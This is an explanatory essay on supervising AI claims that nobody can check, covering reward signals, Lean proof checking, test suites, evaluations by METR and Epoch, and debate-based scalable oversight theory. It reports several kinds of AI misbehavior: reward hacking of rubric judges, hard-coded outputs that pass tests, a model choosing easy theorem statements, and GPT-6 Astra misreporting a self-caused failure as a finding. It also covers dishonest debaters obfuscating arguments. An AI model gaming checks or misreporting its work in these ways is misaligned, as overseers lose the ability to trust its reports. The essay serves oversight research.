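# Overseeing AI Claims That No One Can Check

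## What it means for a claim to have no answer anyone can check

Overseeing an AI system means judging its outputs well enough to correct them, train on them or decide not to rely on them. This is easiest when there is ground truth, a correct answer that someone knows independently of the system. A program can check a formal proof line by line, or run software against tests. But people also ask assistants why a friend acted as she did, or how someone's childhood affected them, and often nobody knows the answer. Recent work on supervising AI bears on how to oversee replies to such questions, and so does counseling research, in which psychologists have for decades judged what therapists tell clients about the clients themselves.

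Suppose a user writes that their brother stopped calling after their mother's funeral, and adds that the family sent him to live with an aunt when he was nine. The assistant replies that he is pulling away because he resents having been the child the family sent away. That is one sentence, but an overseer who wants to check it has four different jobs:

1. What the user said. The silence, the funeral and the aunt all come from the user's message, so a reader can compare the reply with the message and see whether the assistant got them right. (Whether the user remembers correctly is a separate matter.)
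2. A past event. "The child the family sent away" implies that the brother went and any other children stayed, which the user never quite said. School registers or an old letter from the aunt might confirm it.
3. A prediction. "Pulling away" describes a direction. If the assistant is right, the brother should go on withdrawing, and the coming year will count for or against that.
4. A motive. The assistant asserts that the brother feels resentment about the aunt, and also that this resentment is what stopped the calls. He might well feel it and have stopped calling for some other reason, perhaps because their mother was the one who used to nag him into it. Nothing will settle this.

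Confirming some claims in a reply can make the claims no one can check seem more credible. An overseer who finds the school register and then sees a year pass without a call has confirmed much of the reply, but the same facts fit a brother who is grieving or who fell out with the user over the house. It therefore makes sense to grade each claim separately. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a study of how language models give way when users push an answer on them, treats the difficulty of verification as a property of the claim, not the task. In its logic puzzles, the effort needed to reject a wrong answer is roughly the smallest number of clues that together rule it out, and this number can differ widely between two wrong answers to the same puzzle. A reply about a family has no such measure, but it can still mix claims that are easy to check with claims that no one can check.

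### Why the answer may be missing

Sometimes checking a claim costs too much. The school archive may be in another country, and paying a researcher for a week is a lot to spend on one chat message. More money solves this problem by definition. A better overseer, such as an AI system that searches archives quickly and well, also solves it.

The prediction can't be checked until its outcome is known, and more money won't make that happen sooner. An overseer can at least write the prediction down in a form that could turn out false ("no call before his birthday") and wait. Developers who need a training signal today can use past cases whose outcomes are known. Griffin (2026) notes in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that some tasks nobody can easily grade on sight, such as writing a good document on company culture, may still affect something measurable like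 profit. That signal is slow and noisy, since many other things also affect profit.

Only the brother has any direct view of what he feels, and spending more money cannot provide a second one. A good interviewer may get a more candid answer from him than a clumsy one, so a better overseer helps somewhat. But his answer is still the testimony of one witness, who may be lying or may not understand his own silence.

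Evidence can also disappear. The mother could have explained why the family chose him, but she is dead. If the aunt threw out the mother's letters and no copies exist, neither a larger budget nor a cleverer overseer can recover their contents.

Finally, there may be no single fact to find. The brother might feel resentment, grief and some embarrassment at having waited so long, and there may be no fact about which one stops him from calling. Or he may never have formed a definite attitude. More money or skill can't produce an answer in these cases, but a better overseer can recognize them and give a lower score to a reply that flatly names one motive.

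Some outcomes are also too dangerous to observe, which is Griffin's main concern. Testing a drug directly on patients is informative, but if the drug fails, the patient is already dead. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, nobody can safely release a misaligned superintelligence to see what happens. The risk is milder in the family example, where a user who confronts the brother with the theory might get an answer but might also end what contact remains.

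Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts part of this into mathematics. Let X be the prompt and Y the target output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the prompt, and I(X;Y) is the amount of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. The highest reliability any model can reach on the task is then

R = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

and the shortfall splits into two terms:

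1 − R = δr + δu

The first term, δr, is the resolvable gap, which further information could close. The second, δu, is the subjective gap, which no intervention closes because it comes from information that has no determinate value. A formal proof has neither gap. Medical diagnosis has only the resolvable gap, because more tests can help. Majumdar counts open-ended advice among the tasks with a subjective gap.

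As a made-up example, suppose four explanations of the brother's silence are equally likely at the start, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. The conversation rules out two of them, removing 1 bit, so R is 0.5. Neither a larger model nor a judge can get past that ceiling by reading only this conversation. If a phone call to the aunt would decide between the two remaining explanations, the missing half is all δr. If the brother's motive is itself indeterminate between them, the missing half is all δu. The lost letters fit neither term very well, because their contents were determinate but nobody can now supply them. In practice they belong with the permanent gap.

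Indeterminacy also distorts grading. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when an item may have more than one correct rating. If a rater must answer yes or no to "is this comment toxic?" and thinks either answer is reasonable, the recorded answer shows a certainty the rater never had. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. When they compared five commercial language models as graders of toxicity, the usual selection method chose one that performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for indeterminacy. Toxicity is a different matter from motive, but a panel that had to vote for one reason behind the brother's silence would probably also appear more certain than its members were.

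### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

AI safety researchers more often sort tasks by how well people can judge the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, takes a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. The paper's examples are proving a mathematical result and writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, for example about what a research paper implies.

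Identifying objects in an image is also fuzzy on this account, even though people are good at it. Anyone can see whether a picture shows a bus, but hardly anyone could specify what makes it a picture of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues therefore distinguish hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. Systematic flaws matter because using many judges tends to cancel out scattered errors but not shared ones. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists supposed light waves to travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up.

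When a task is hard to supervise, human approval is weak evidence that the work is correct, and training on that approval makes it weaker. The training pushes a model toward work that looks correct to its reviewers, so the errors that remain are the kind reviewers miss.

The reply about the brother raises both a crisp question and a fuzzy one. Whether the family sent away only one child is crisp, even if every register has burned, because crispness concerns the criteria for an answer, not whether anyone can get one. The question of motive is fuzzy. It is difficult to say whether it is also hard to supervise, because showing that people's judgments are systematically flawed requires some cases where the truth is known. Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments on tasks that experts judge easily and laypeople do not, with the experts' verdicts as ground truth. For motives, we would still need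 to establish whether the experts know. Bowkis and colleagues name psychology as a field where repeated research corrects errors less effectively than in physics, since its hypotheses are hard to verify with confidence.

### Ratings, judges and automatic checks

During training, an overseer's verdict becomes a reward, a number that the training process adjusts the model to raise. Human ratings are the oldest of the signals now widely used for assistants. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and training then steers the assistant toward answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems whose goals are hard to specify, and describes its present role as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences.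 If raters who have never met the brother like the reply about him, the assistant learns to write more replies like it.

An LLM judge is a language model that replaces the raters, often scoring responses against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a set-up in which each prompt has its own list of criteria, with positive weights for desirable properties and negative weights for undesirable ones. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula combines the weighted marks into a single reward. A rubric for the user's message might add points for acknowledging the loss and subtract points for stating a guess as fact. Someone could add "names the true motive" to the list, but the judge could only mark it by how plausible the stated motive seemed. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*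 (2026), reasoning in general has the same problem, because without ground truth the text alone does not distinguish a fabricated but plausible step from a valid one. A model can also learn to exploit a judge's flaws, which researchers call reward hacking.

The third signal is the verifiable reward, which a program computes by comparing an answer with a key, running tests or checking a proof. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, says that the program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, and that developers can reason about what they are pushing the model toward. It advises making a task verifiable if at all possible. Verifiable rewards can still involve a little judgment. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a checker built on a standard algebra library failed to recognize −4in and −4ni as the same answer,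 so the researchers had a language model compare each answer with the reference. A judge of the brother's motive has no such reference to use.

Developers combine these signals. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a reasoning model that was fine-tuned on example answers, then tuned on preferences, then trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Which signal a question gets depends on how developers classify it, and the usual label for everything a program can't check is rather crude. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), for example, calls a task non-verifiable when its criteria are subjective, as in aesthetics and creativity. That description may fit the question of whether a poem is beautiful, but whether the brother resents what happened when he was nine probably isn't a matter of taste, even if nobody can find out.

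Scalable oversight methods aim to let a weaker overseer accurately supervise a more capable AI system. Bowkis and colleagues describe a common strategy of breaking a hard-to-supervise task into subtasks that people can judge more easily, then combining those judgments to assess the whole. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, who may need to examine only the one disputed step that the argument rests on. Splitting the reply about the brother into four parts is a small example of decomposition, but some of the parts remain fuzzy, a limit that Bowkis and colleagues raise. They think decomposition still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, though they regard combining pieces of correlated evidence as an unsolved problem. They also discuss training a model on tasks that people can supervise and hoping that the skill carries over to harder ones.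 But without a way to evaluate the harder tasks, nobody can directly measure whether it does.

### Interpretation in counseling research

Counseling researchers would call the motive in the assistant's reply an interpretation. *A Systematic Review of the Association Between Interpretations* (Zilcha-Mano, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) takes its broadest definition of the term from the psychotherapy researcher Clara Hill. An interpretation goes beyond what a person has said or recognized and offers a new meaning, reason or explanation for their behavior, thoughts or feelings. Saying that the brother resents the family is an interpretation because it offers a motive rather than just repeating that he stopped calling.

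One of the review's worked examples is much like the brother case. A therapist notices that a client, first with a partner and then with a friend, badly needed support, felt that the other person was too busy to see it, gave up on asking and withdrew. The therapist offers this to the client as a pattern in their most important relationships. In the brother case, the assistant also joined two facts into an explanation, but it had far less material and was explaining a man who was not there.

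The field faced this problem long before language models existed, because interpretation is a central tool of psychodynamic therapy, which looks for unconscious conflicts behind a person's suffering. An interpretation concerns something the client has not recognized, so the client cannot simply confirm it from memory, and the therapist has no record to check it against. Researchers who wanted to know whether accurate interpretations help clients more than inaccurate ones needed a way to score accuracy, so they used judges. The review includes studies from 1986 and 1988 that did this.

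They are also the only two of its 18 studies that measured accuracy or quality. Most of the others recorded how much or how often therapists interpreted, and what followed, such as the client's insight, the working relationship or the symptoms at the end of treatment. One group of researchers coded clients as having insight if they expressed an understanding of themselves and could give patterns or reasons for what they do, so even a client who confidently adopted a wrong explanation would qualify.

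Zilcha-Mano and colleagues relay advice, based on clinical experience and a few studies, that therapists should offer an interpretation as a tentative hypothesis rather than as objective truth. The therapist can then see how the client responds and drop the interpretation if it isn't useful. The assistant stated the brother's resentment as a fact, and it can get only the user's reaction, not the brother's.

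## Direct checking: how proofs and code are overseen

Oversight is easiest when a computer can do the checking. Software can check a very long proof, regardless of who wrote it. Tests can check programs in a similar way, though less completely. People still have to do some of the work in both cases.

### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check them. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. He uses it mainly because of Mathlib, a large shared library of formalized mathematics. The theorem that the square of an odd number is odd is a small example of how the check works.

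1. Someone writes the statement in Lean, including what "odd" means. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1.
2. Someone writes a proof. On paper it takes one line: (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which again has the form "twice something, plus one". In Lean, authors mostly write short commands called tactics, which search for the detailed steps. Polu, Han and Sutskever, in an early OpenAI post on formal mathematics, compare those detailed steps to assembly code, because people find them hard to write by hand.
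3. A small program at the core of Lean, the kernel, goes through the detailed steps. It accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems. One bad step sinks the proof.

The check does not depend on who wrote the proof, whether a professor, a stranger or a language model that failed a thousand times first. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, and quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, on how it lets people who have never met work together. Some mathematicians also want their own work checked. Slides published by Lean (2026) quote Peter Scholze, who in 2020 challenged others to formalize one of his theorems because he still had small doubts about the proof.

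An overseer still has to trust the kernel. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false result through, and it may have others. One safeguard, described in *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), is to keep the kernel small and let people export a proof and check it with a separate program. An overseer also has to look for loopholes. For example, Lean authors can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that a "sorry" in one lemma lets through everything built on it. A computer can easily search for such gaps.

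Then someone has to run the check, which can be hard. When Anthropic formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it sent 13 million lines of code to Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who runs the Xena blog about Lean. He recounts in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

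### What a test suite verifies

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares each result with the result the test's author expected. Suppose a hotel wants a function that takes a guest's arrival and departure dates and returns the number of nights to bill. One test might check that a stay from 3 March to 5 March is billed as two nights. The manager can run this test even if she can't read the code.

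But a function that subtracts one day of the month from the other passes the test, even though it bills a guest who stays from 30 January to 2 February for minus 28 nights. A second test would catch that bug. There will always be stays that no test covers, whereas the proof about odd numbers covers every odd number. Programmers can also cover every case by proving things about their code, as long as they can write down what they want to prove.

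A written description of what the function should do has to reflect what the manager wants. A guest who checks in at one in the morning on 4 March has used the room on the night of the 3rd, and the hotel probably wants to charge for it. If nobody thought of this case, the tests won't cover it, and the function can pass them all and still do something the manager didn't want.

The code may also pass every test and still be badly written. It could contain a list of every stay in the hotel's records with the right answer beside each, or it could work out the answers properly but be so tangled that nobody can change it when the hotel introduces a half-day rate. Mathematicians have a similar worry about formal proofs, because Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof even if others can't build on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, like the idea of putting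 the whole subject into a formal language, but they warn that a hasty effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

### When the statement is wrong

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any exponent n of 3 or more. Xena gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it ranges over Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed.

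This mistake does little harm, since nobody will be able to prove the false version. A worse mistake would produce a statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one. If the author accidentally fixed n at 4, Lean would accept a proof of that case alone, which Fermat had already proved, and nothing would look wrong to someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof.

A mathematician who knows Lean can catch this by reading the statement, if the statement is short. Xena describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 hold the definitions that matter.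 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the catalog's exceptional cases. He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that its system proved it. This is reasonable, since an error in one of the definitions would probably have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove. But the proof does not rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier.

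The risk grows when the same system writes both the statement and the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that researchers give Axiom's prover a problem in ordinary language, which the model translates into Lean and then proves. A separate checker verifies every step of the proof, but somebody has to judge the translation by reading both versions.

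### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI cautioned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

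Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes an error found within a day, a wrong sign that broke both an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three manuscripts, none of which came with Lean code.

The three withdrawals are weak evidence that Lean works, because they all came from one mistake and so count as a single event. More than half of the manuscripts had no code, so a random error would probably have been in one of those anyway. The way Lean checks proofs is a better reason to trust the formalized results. A wrong sign usually produces a step that doesn't follow, and Lean's kernel rejects such steps.

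That protection covers only what the code states. According to Xena, 290 theorems in the release come with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one manuscript, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers this result impressive in its own right, but it isn't the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that it did.

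A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI claimed to have disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI's six manuscripts also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the Lean proof doesn't cover that claim, so an overseer has to judge it in some other way.

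Buzzard wrote in November that for many of the October papers, nobody had yet compared the Lean statement with the written one or run the other basic tests. People just hadn't got round to it, and he had no reason to expect failures.

### How a check becomes a training signal

Checks like these can also supply verifiable rewards for training. Suppose a developer samples eight attempts at a problem from a model, and a checker gives each one a 1 if it passes and a 0 if it fails. Two pass, so the average score is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each attempt then gets a weight equal to its score minus the average:

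- +0.75 for each of the two that passed
- −0.25 for each of the six that failed

Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and the others less likely, and the developer repeats this over many problems. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. No one has to read the attempts. Since the reward depends only on the check, researchers who train models on a debate judge's verdict use training on this reward as an upper benchmark for their results.

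A check used as a training reward keeps its weaknesses. A hotel function that hard-codes the tested stays earns the same reward of 1 as a function that counts nights, so training makes both more likely. If a developer rewarded a model for any theorem that Lean accepts and let it write its own statements, the model would score well by choosing easy ones, so someone else has to choose the statement first.

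### Whether the gains carry over

Training of this kind has made models much better at mathematics and programming, but how much of that improvement extends to work that someone has to judge is less clear. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and cautioned that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up in the same way. It saw no speed-up on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, which is too little to rule one out.

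The best-known measure of progress is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling about every four months. But a task's difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty climbs steadily beyond that. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

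In November 2026, METR updated the chart with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models scored arguments worse than people did.

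It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That improvement is somewhat hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless METR's bar is lower than usefulness to its own staff, but the models did improve. The philosophy result needs a different caution because the quality of a philosophical argument has no answer key. The standard was presumably other people's judgments, so a model that falls short agrees with people less than they agree with each other, which may well mean that its judgment is worse.

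Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples. Given many samples of Epoch's charts, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

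Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the task set because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. That makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it means the average excludes a task the model could usually do.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) finds a much bigger gap in companies' data about their own use of AI. He used benchmark results to estimate the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time. His estimates were 33 times what OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times what Google found. He argues that benchmarks with mechanical scoring favor clearly defined tasks. He is probably right, but everyday work also differs from benchmarks in other ways. The request may be vague, or only a colleague may have the information the model needs. The ratios combine all these differences, so we can't tell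 from them how much of the gap is due to the lack of an automatic check.

People who follow this evidence disagree about how AI will progress. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in June 2026 that models would reach a lower plateau on tasks that nobody can verify. Anthropic's account of AI progress treats all the skills it measures as rising together. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

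Some of this disagreement comes from how the gap is measured. Suppose models score 40 on verifiable tasks and 20 on open-ended ones, and a year later they score 80 and 40. Both scores have doubled, which supports the view that skills rise together. The gap has also doubled, from 20 points to 40, which supports the view that it is growing. Ord predicts that scores on open-ended tasks will eventually plateau, and the fact that they are still rising can't refute that. METR's results on evaluation design do show that models had not hit a ceiling a year ago. Overall, there is good evidence that a gap exists but little evidence that it is permanent.

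### Being worse and being hard to judge

People in this dispute tend to confuse whether models do worse on tasks that no program can score with whether anyone can tell how well models do on them.

METR and Epoch could measure how models did on their fuzzy tasks because experienced people can apparently judge the work, at least for the most part. No program could grade a chart for clarity, but Epoch's staff could see that one was cluttered. METR's researchers design evaluations professionally and can recognize a useless one. We can therefore learn little from their results about how models do on questions that experienced people can't judge, such as why someone's brother stopped calling.

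In a closer example from Epoch, Hong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the models' output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the write-up might well have believed it. Epoch's staff could trace the problem to the settings, but someone given a wrong explanation of the brother's silence would have no settings to inspect.

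Using another model as the judge doesn't solve this problem, at least for now. In METR's philosophy task, the models tested as graders did worse than people.

Progress over time is even harder to judge. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. If scores on these tasks rise, the models may be doing better work, or they may have learned to produce work whose faults graders miss. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training on human approval encourages the second. Even if the gap closed completely, researchers would therefore need an independent check before they could say the models had caught up.

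## Theory: what debate and decomposition guarantee, and what they assume

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for supervising AI on tasks that a person cannot judge unaided. All three break a hard judgment into easier ones. Debate, one of the three, has the most developed theory. Under certain assumptions, a judge can reach the right verdict on a whole argument by reading a tiny part of it. Whether this helps a judge decide why someone's brother stopped calling depends on whether those assumptions hold for that question.

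### Three procedures

Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who has copies of that same model as helpers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop:

1. A person takes a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the smaller question. After a few rounds of this, the person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
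3. The model learns to produce the person's final answer directly, without the smaller questions.
4. The person starts again with the improved model as the helper.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can only manage easy questions. The model learns to answer those, which lets the person manage slightly harder ones. This works as long as a person with several copies of the model does at least a little better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. The loop works when someone already knows a good way to split the problem, but as the researchers acknowledge, the puzzles did not test whether people can split messy questions well.

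The loop's standard for a good answer comes entirely from how the person combines the smaller answers, for instance how they weigh cost against usefulness when comparing two designs for a transit system.

Recursive reward modeling keeps human ratings but gives the rater AI assistants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a version in which a user's ratings train a simple agent, that agent helps the user rate a more capable one, and so on. A user who wants to train an agent to write novels might have assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop, which are all simpler jobs than writing a novel.

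The proposal assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it. It also assumes that the assistants check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the novel copies an existing book, training may well produce one that does. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list of things to check and another look for omissions. They leave open whether small errors by the early assistants grow into larger ones later.

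Papers on debate usually call the two competing AI systems Alice and Bob. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, so one wins and the other loses. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, Alice loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. A debate therefore follows one line of argument down to a statement that the judge can assess correctly.

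### Why a weak judge can decide hard questions

Computer scientists had long studied interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Irving and colleagues applied this idea to debate by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They also assumed that both debaters play perfectly.

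A judge of this kind who only looks at a proposed answer can handle problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. With a debate of polynomial length, a suitable judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The extra power comes from the alternating moves. Alice wins if she can choose her opening statement, and then her response to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge ends up ruling for her whatever Bob says.

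Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven.

- Alice has to say how the seven divide between 1–8 and 9–16, and answers four and three. The first number is right, so Bob points to the second half.
- Alice divides the three into one in 9–12 and two in 13–16. Bob points to 13–16.
- Alice divides the two into one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob points to 15–16.
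- Alice now has to name the prime, and picks 15. The judge divides 15 by 3 and rules for Bob.

The judge did a few additions and tested one number. For a range of about a billion numbers, the debate would take 30 splits instead of four, but the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had given the true answer, six, Bob would have had no false half to point to, so the true answer wins under perfect play.

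If the judge could not tell whether 15 is prime, the debate would narrow the dispute to one small question, but the judge would still have to guess the answer. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Saving the judge's time, and the debaters'

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how few bits a judge can read and still decide a debate. In their method, called cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that is wrong. For a logic circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits from Bob identifying a gate, then three more for the gate's output and its two inputs. Those 23 bits are enough to decide the debate. More generally, they prove that for any problem an efficient debate can decide,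 the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

The 2018 theorem also assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of computation and the judge consults people only a few times. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of consultations stays constant however long the task is.

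They treat human judgment as a black box that the computation can query. One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study, citing a clear flaw in its methods, and predicts a three-quarters probability that a person would agree. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The raters' opinion is the standard in this model, and nobody checks separately whether the study is flawed. This is reasonable for methodological flaws if the raters know statistics.

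These protocols require Alice to write out an argument that a person could check from beginning to end with enough patience. Recursive debate avoids this by letting Alice give a short argument and expand only the part that Bob disputes. But a dishonest Alice can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody can find the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in debate experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

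Suppose Alice gives an argument with a thousand steps, one of them false. Bob knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false. If he picks a step at random, the judge will probably find it correct and rule for Alice. Making Bob more capable doesn't necessarily help, because Alice can write such an argument with little computation, while finding the flaw may take more than is feasible.

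In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still splits the claim into subclaims, but Bob now only has to assign each one a probability. Alice must then choose a subclaim and argue that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find the flaw, Bob wins.

If an argument has ten steps and one is false, for example, Bob can rate each step 90% likely to be true. Together those ratings make the argument weak, and if Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't show that any one rating is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice with a similar amount of computing. An honest Alice can win only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't flip when the probabilities of its parts change slightly.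 A July 2026 revision corrects an error that three of the paper's authors found in the first version's definition of stability.

The protocol rejects some true claims because Alice can find no stable argument for them. This is safer than accepting false claims, but it matters for interpretations of people, which often rest on many small signs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability requirement partly by arguing that human judgments are imprecise, so we should distrust a conclusion that depends on their exact values.

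### When the person checking makes mistakes

Someone using a chatbot usually has only one AI system to question, a situation that debate researchers call consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when such a person can safely accept a claim. The person asks for details and checks them. One failed check ends the review with a rejection, and enough passed checks lead to acceptance. Each round needs two numbers, which the theory takes as given:

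- q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is a lower limit on the chance that the person does carry it out correctly.

Together they limit how often a false claim passes in practice:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The review starts with a score of 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. If the person accepts only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20, however cleverly the model replies.

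Suppose a check catches at least half of false claims, so q is 0.5, and the person carries it out correctly 90% of the time. Then q̄ is 0.55 and the claim must pass six checks. But a true claim can fail if the person makes a mistake. Even with a model that always answers well, the theory guarantees a true claim only a 53% chance of passing all six. Raising the person's accuracy to 99% reduces the number of checks to five and raises the guarantee to 95%.

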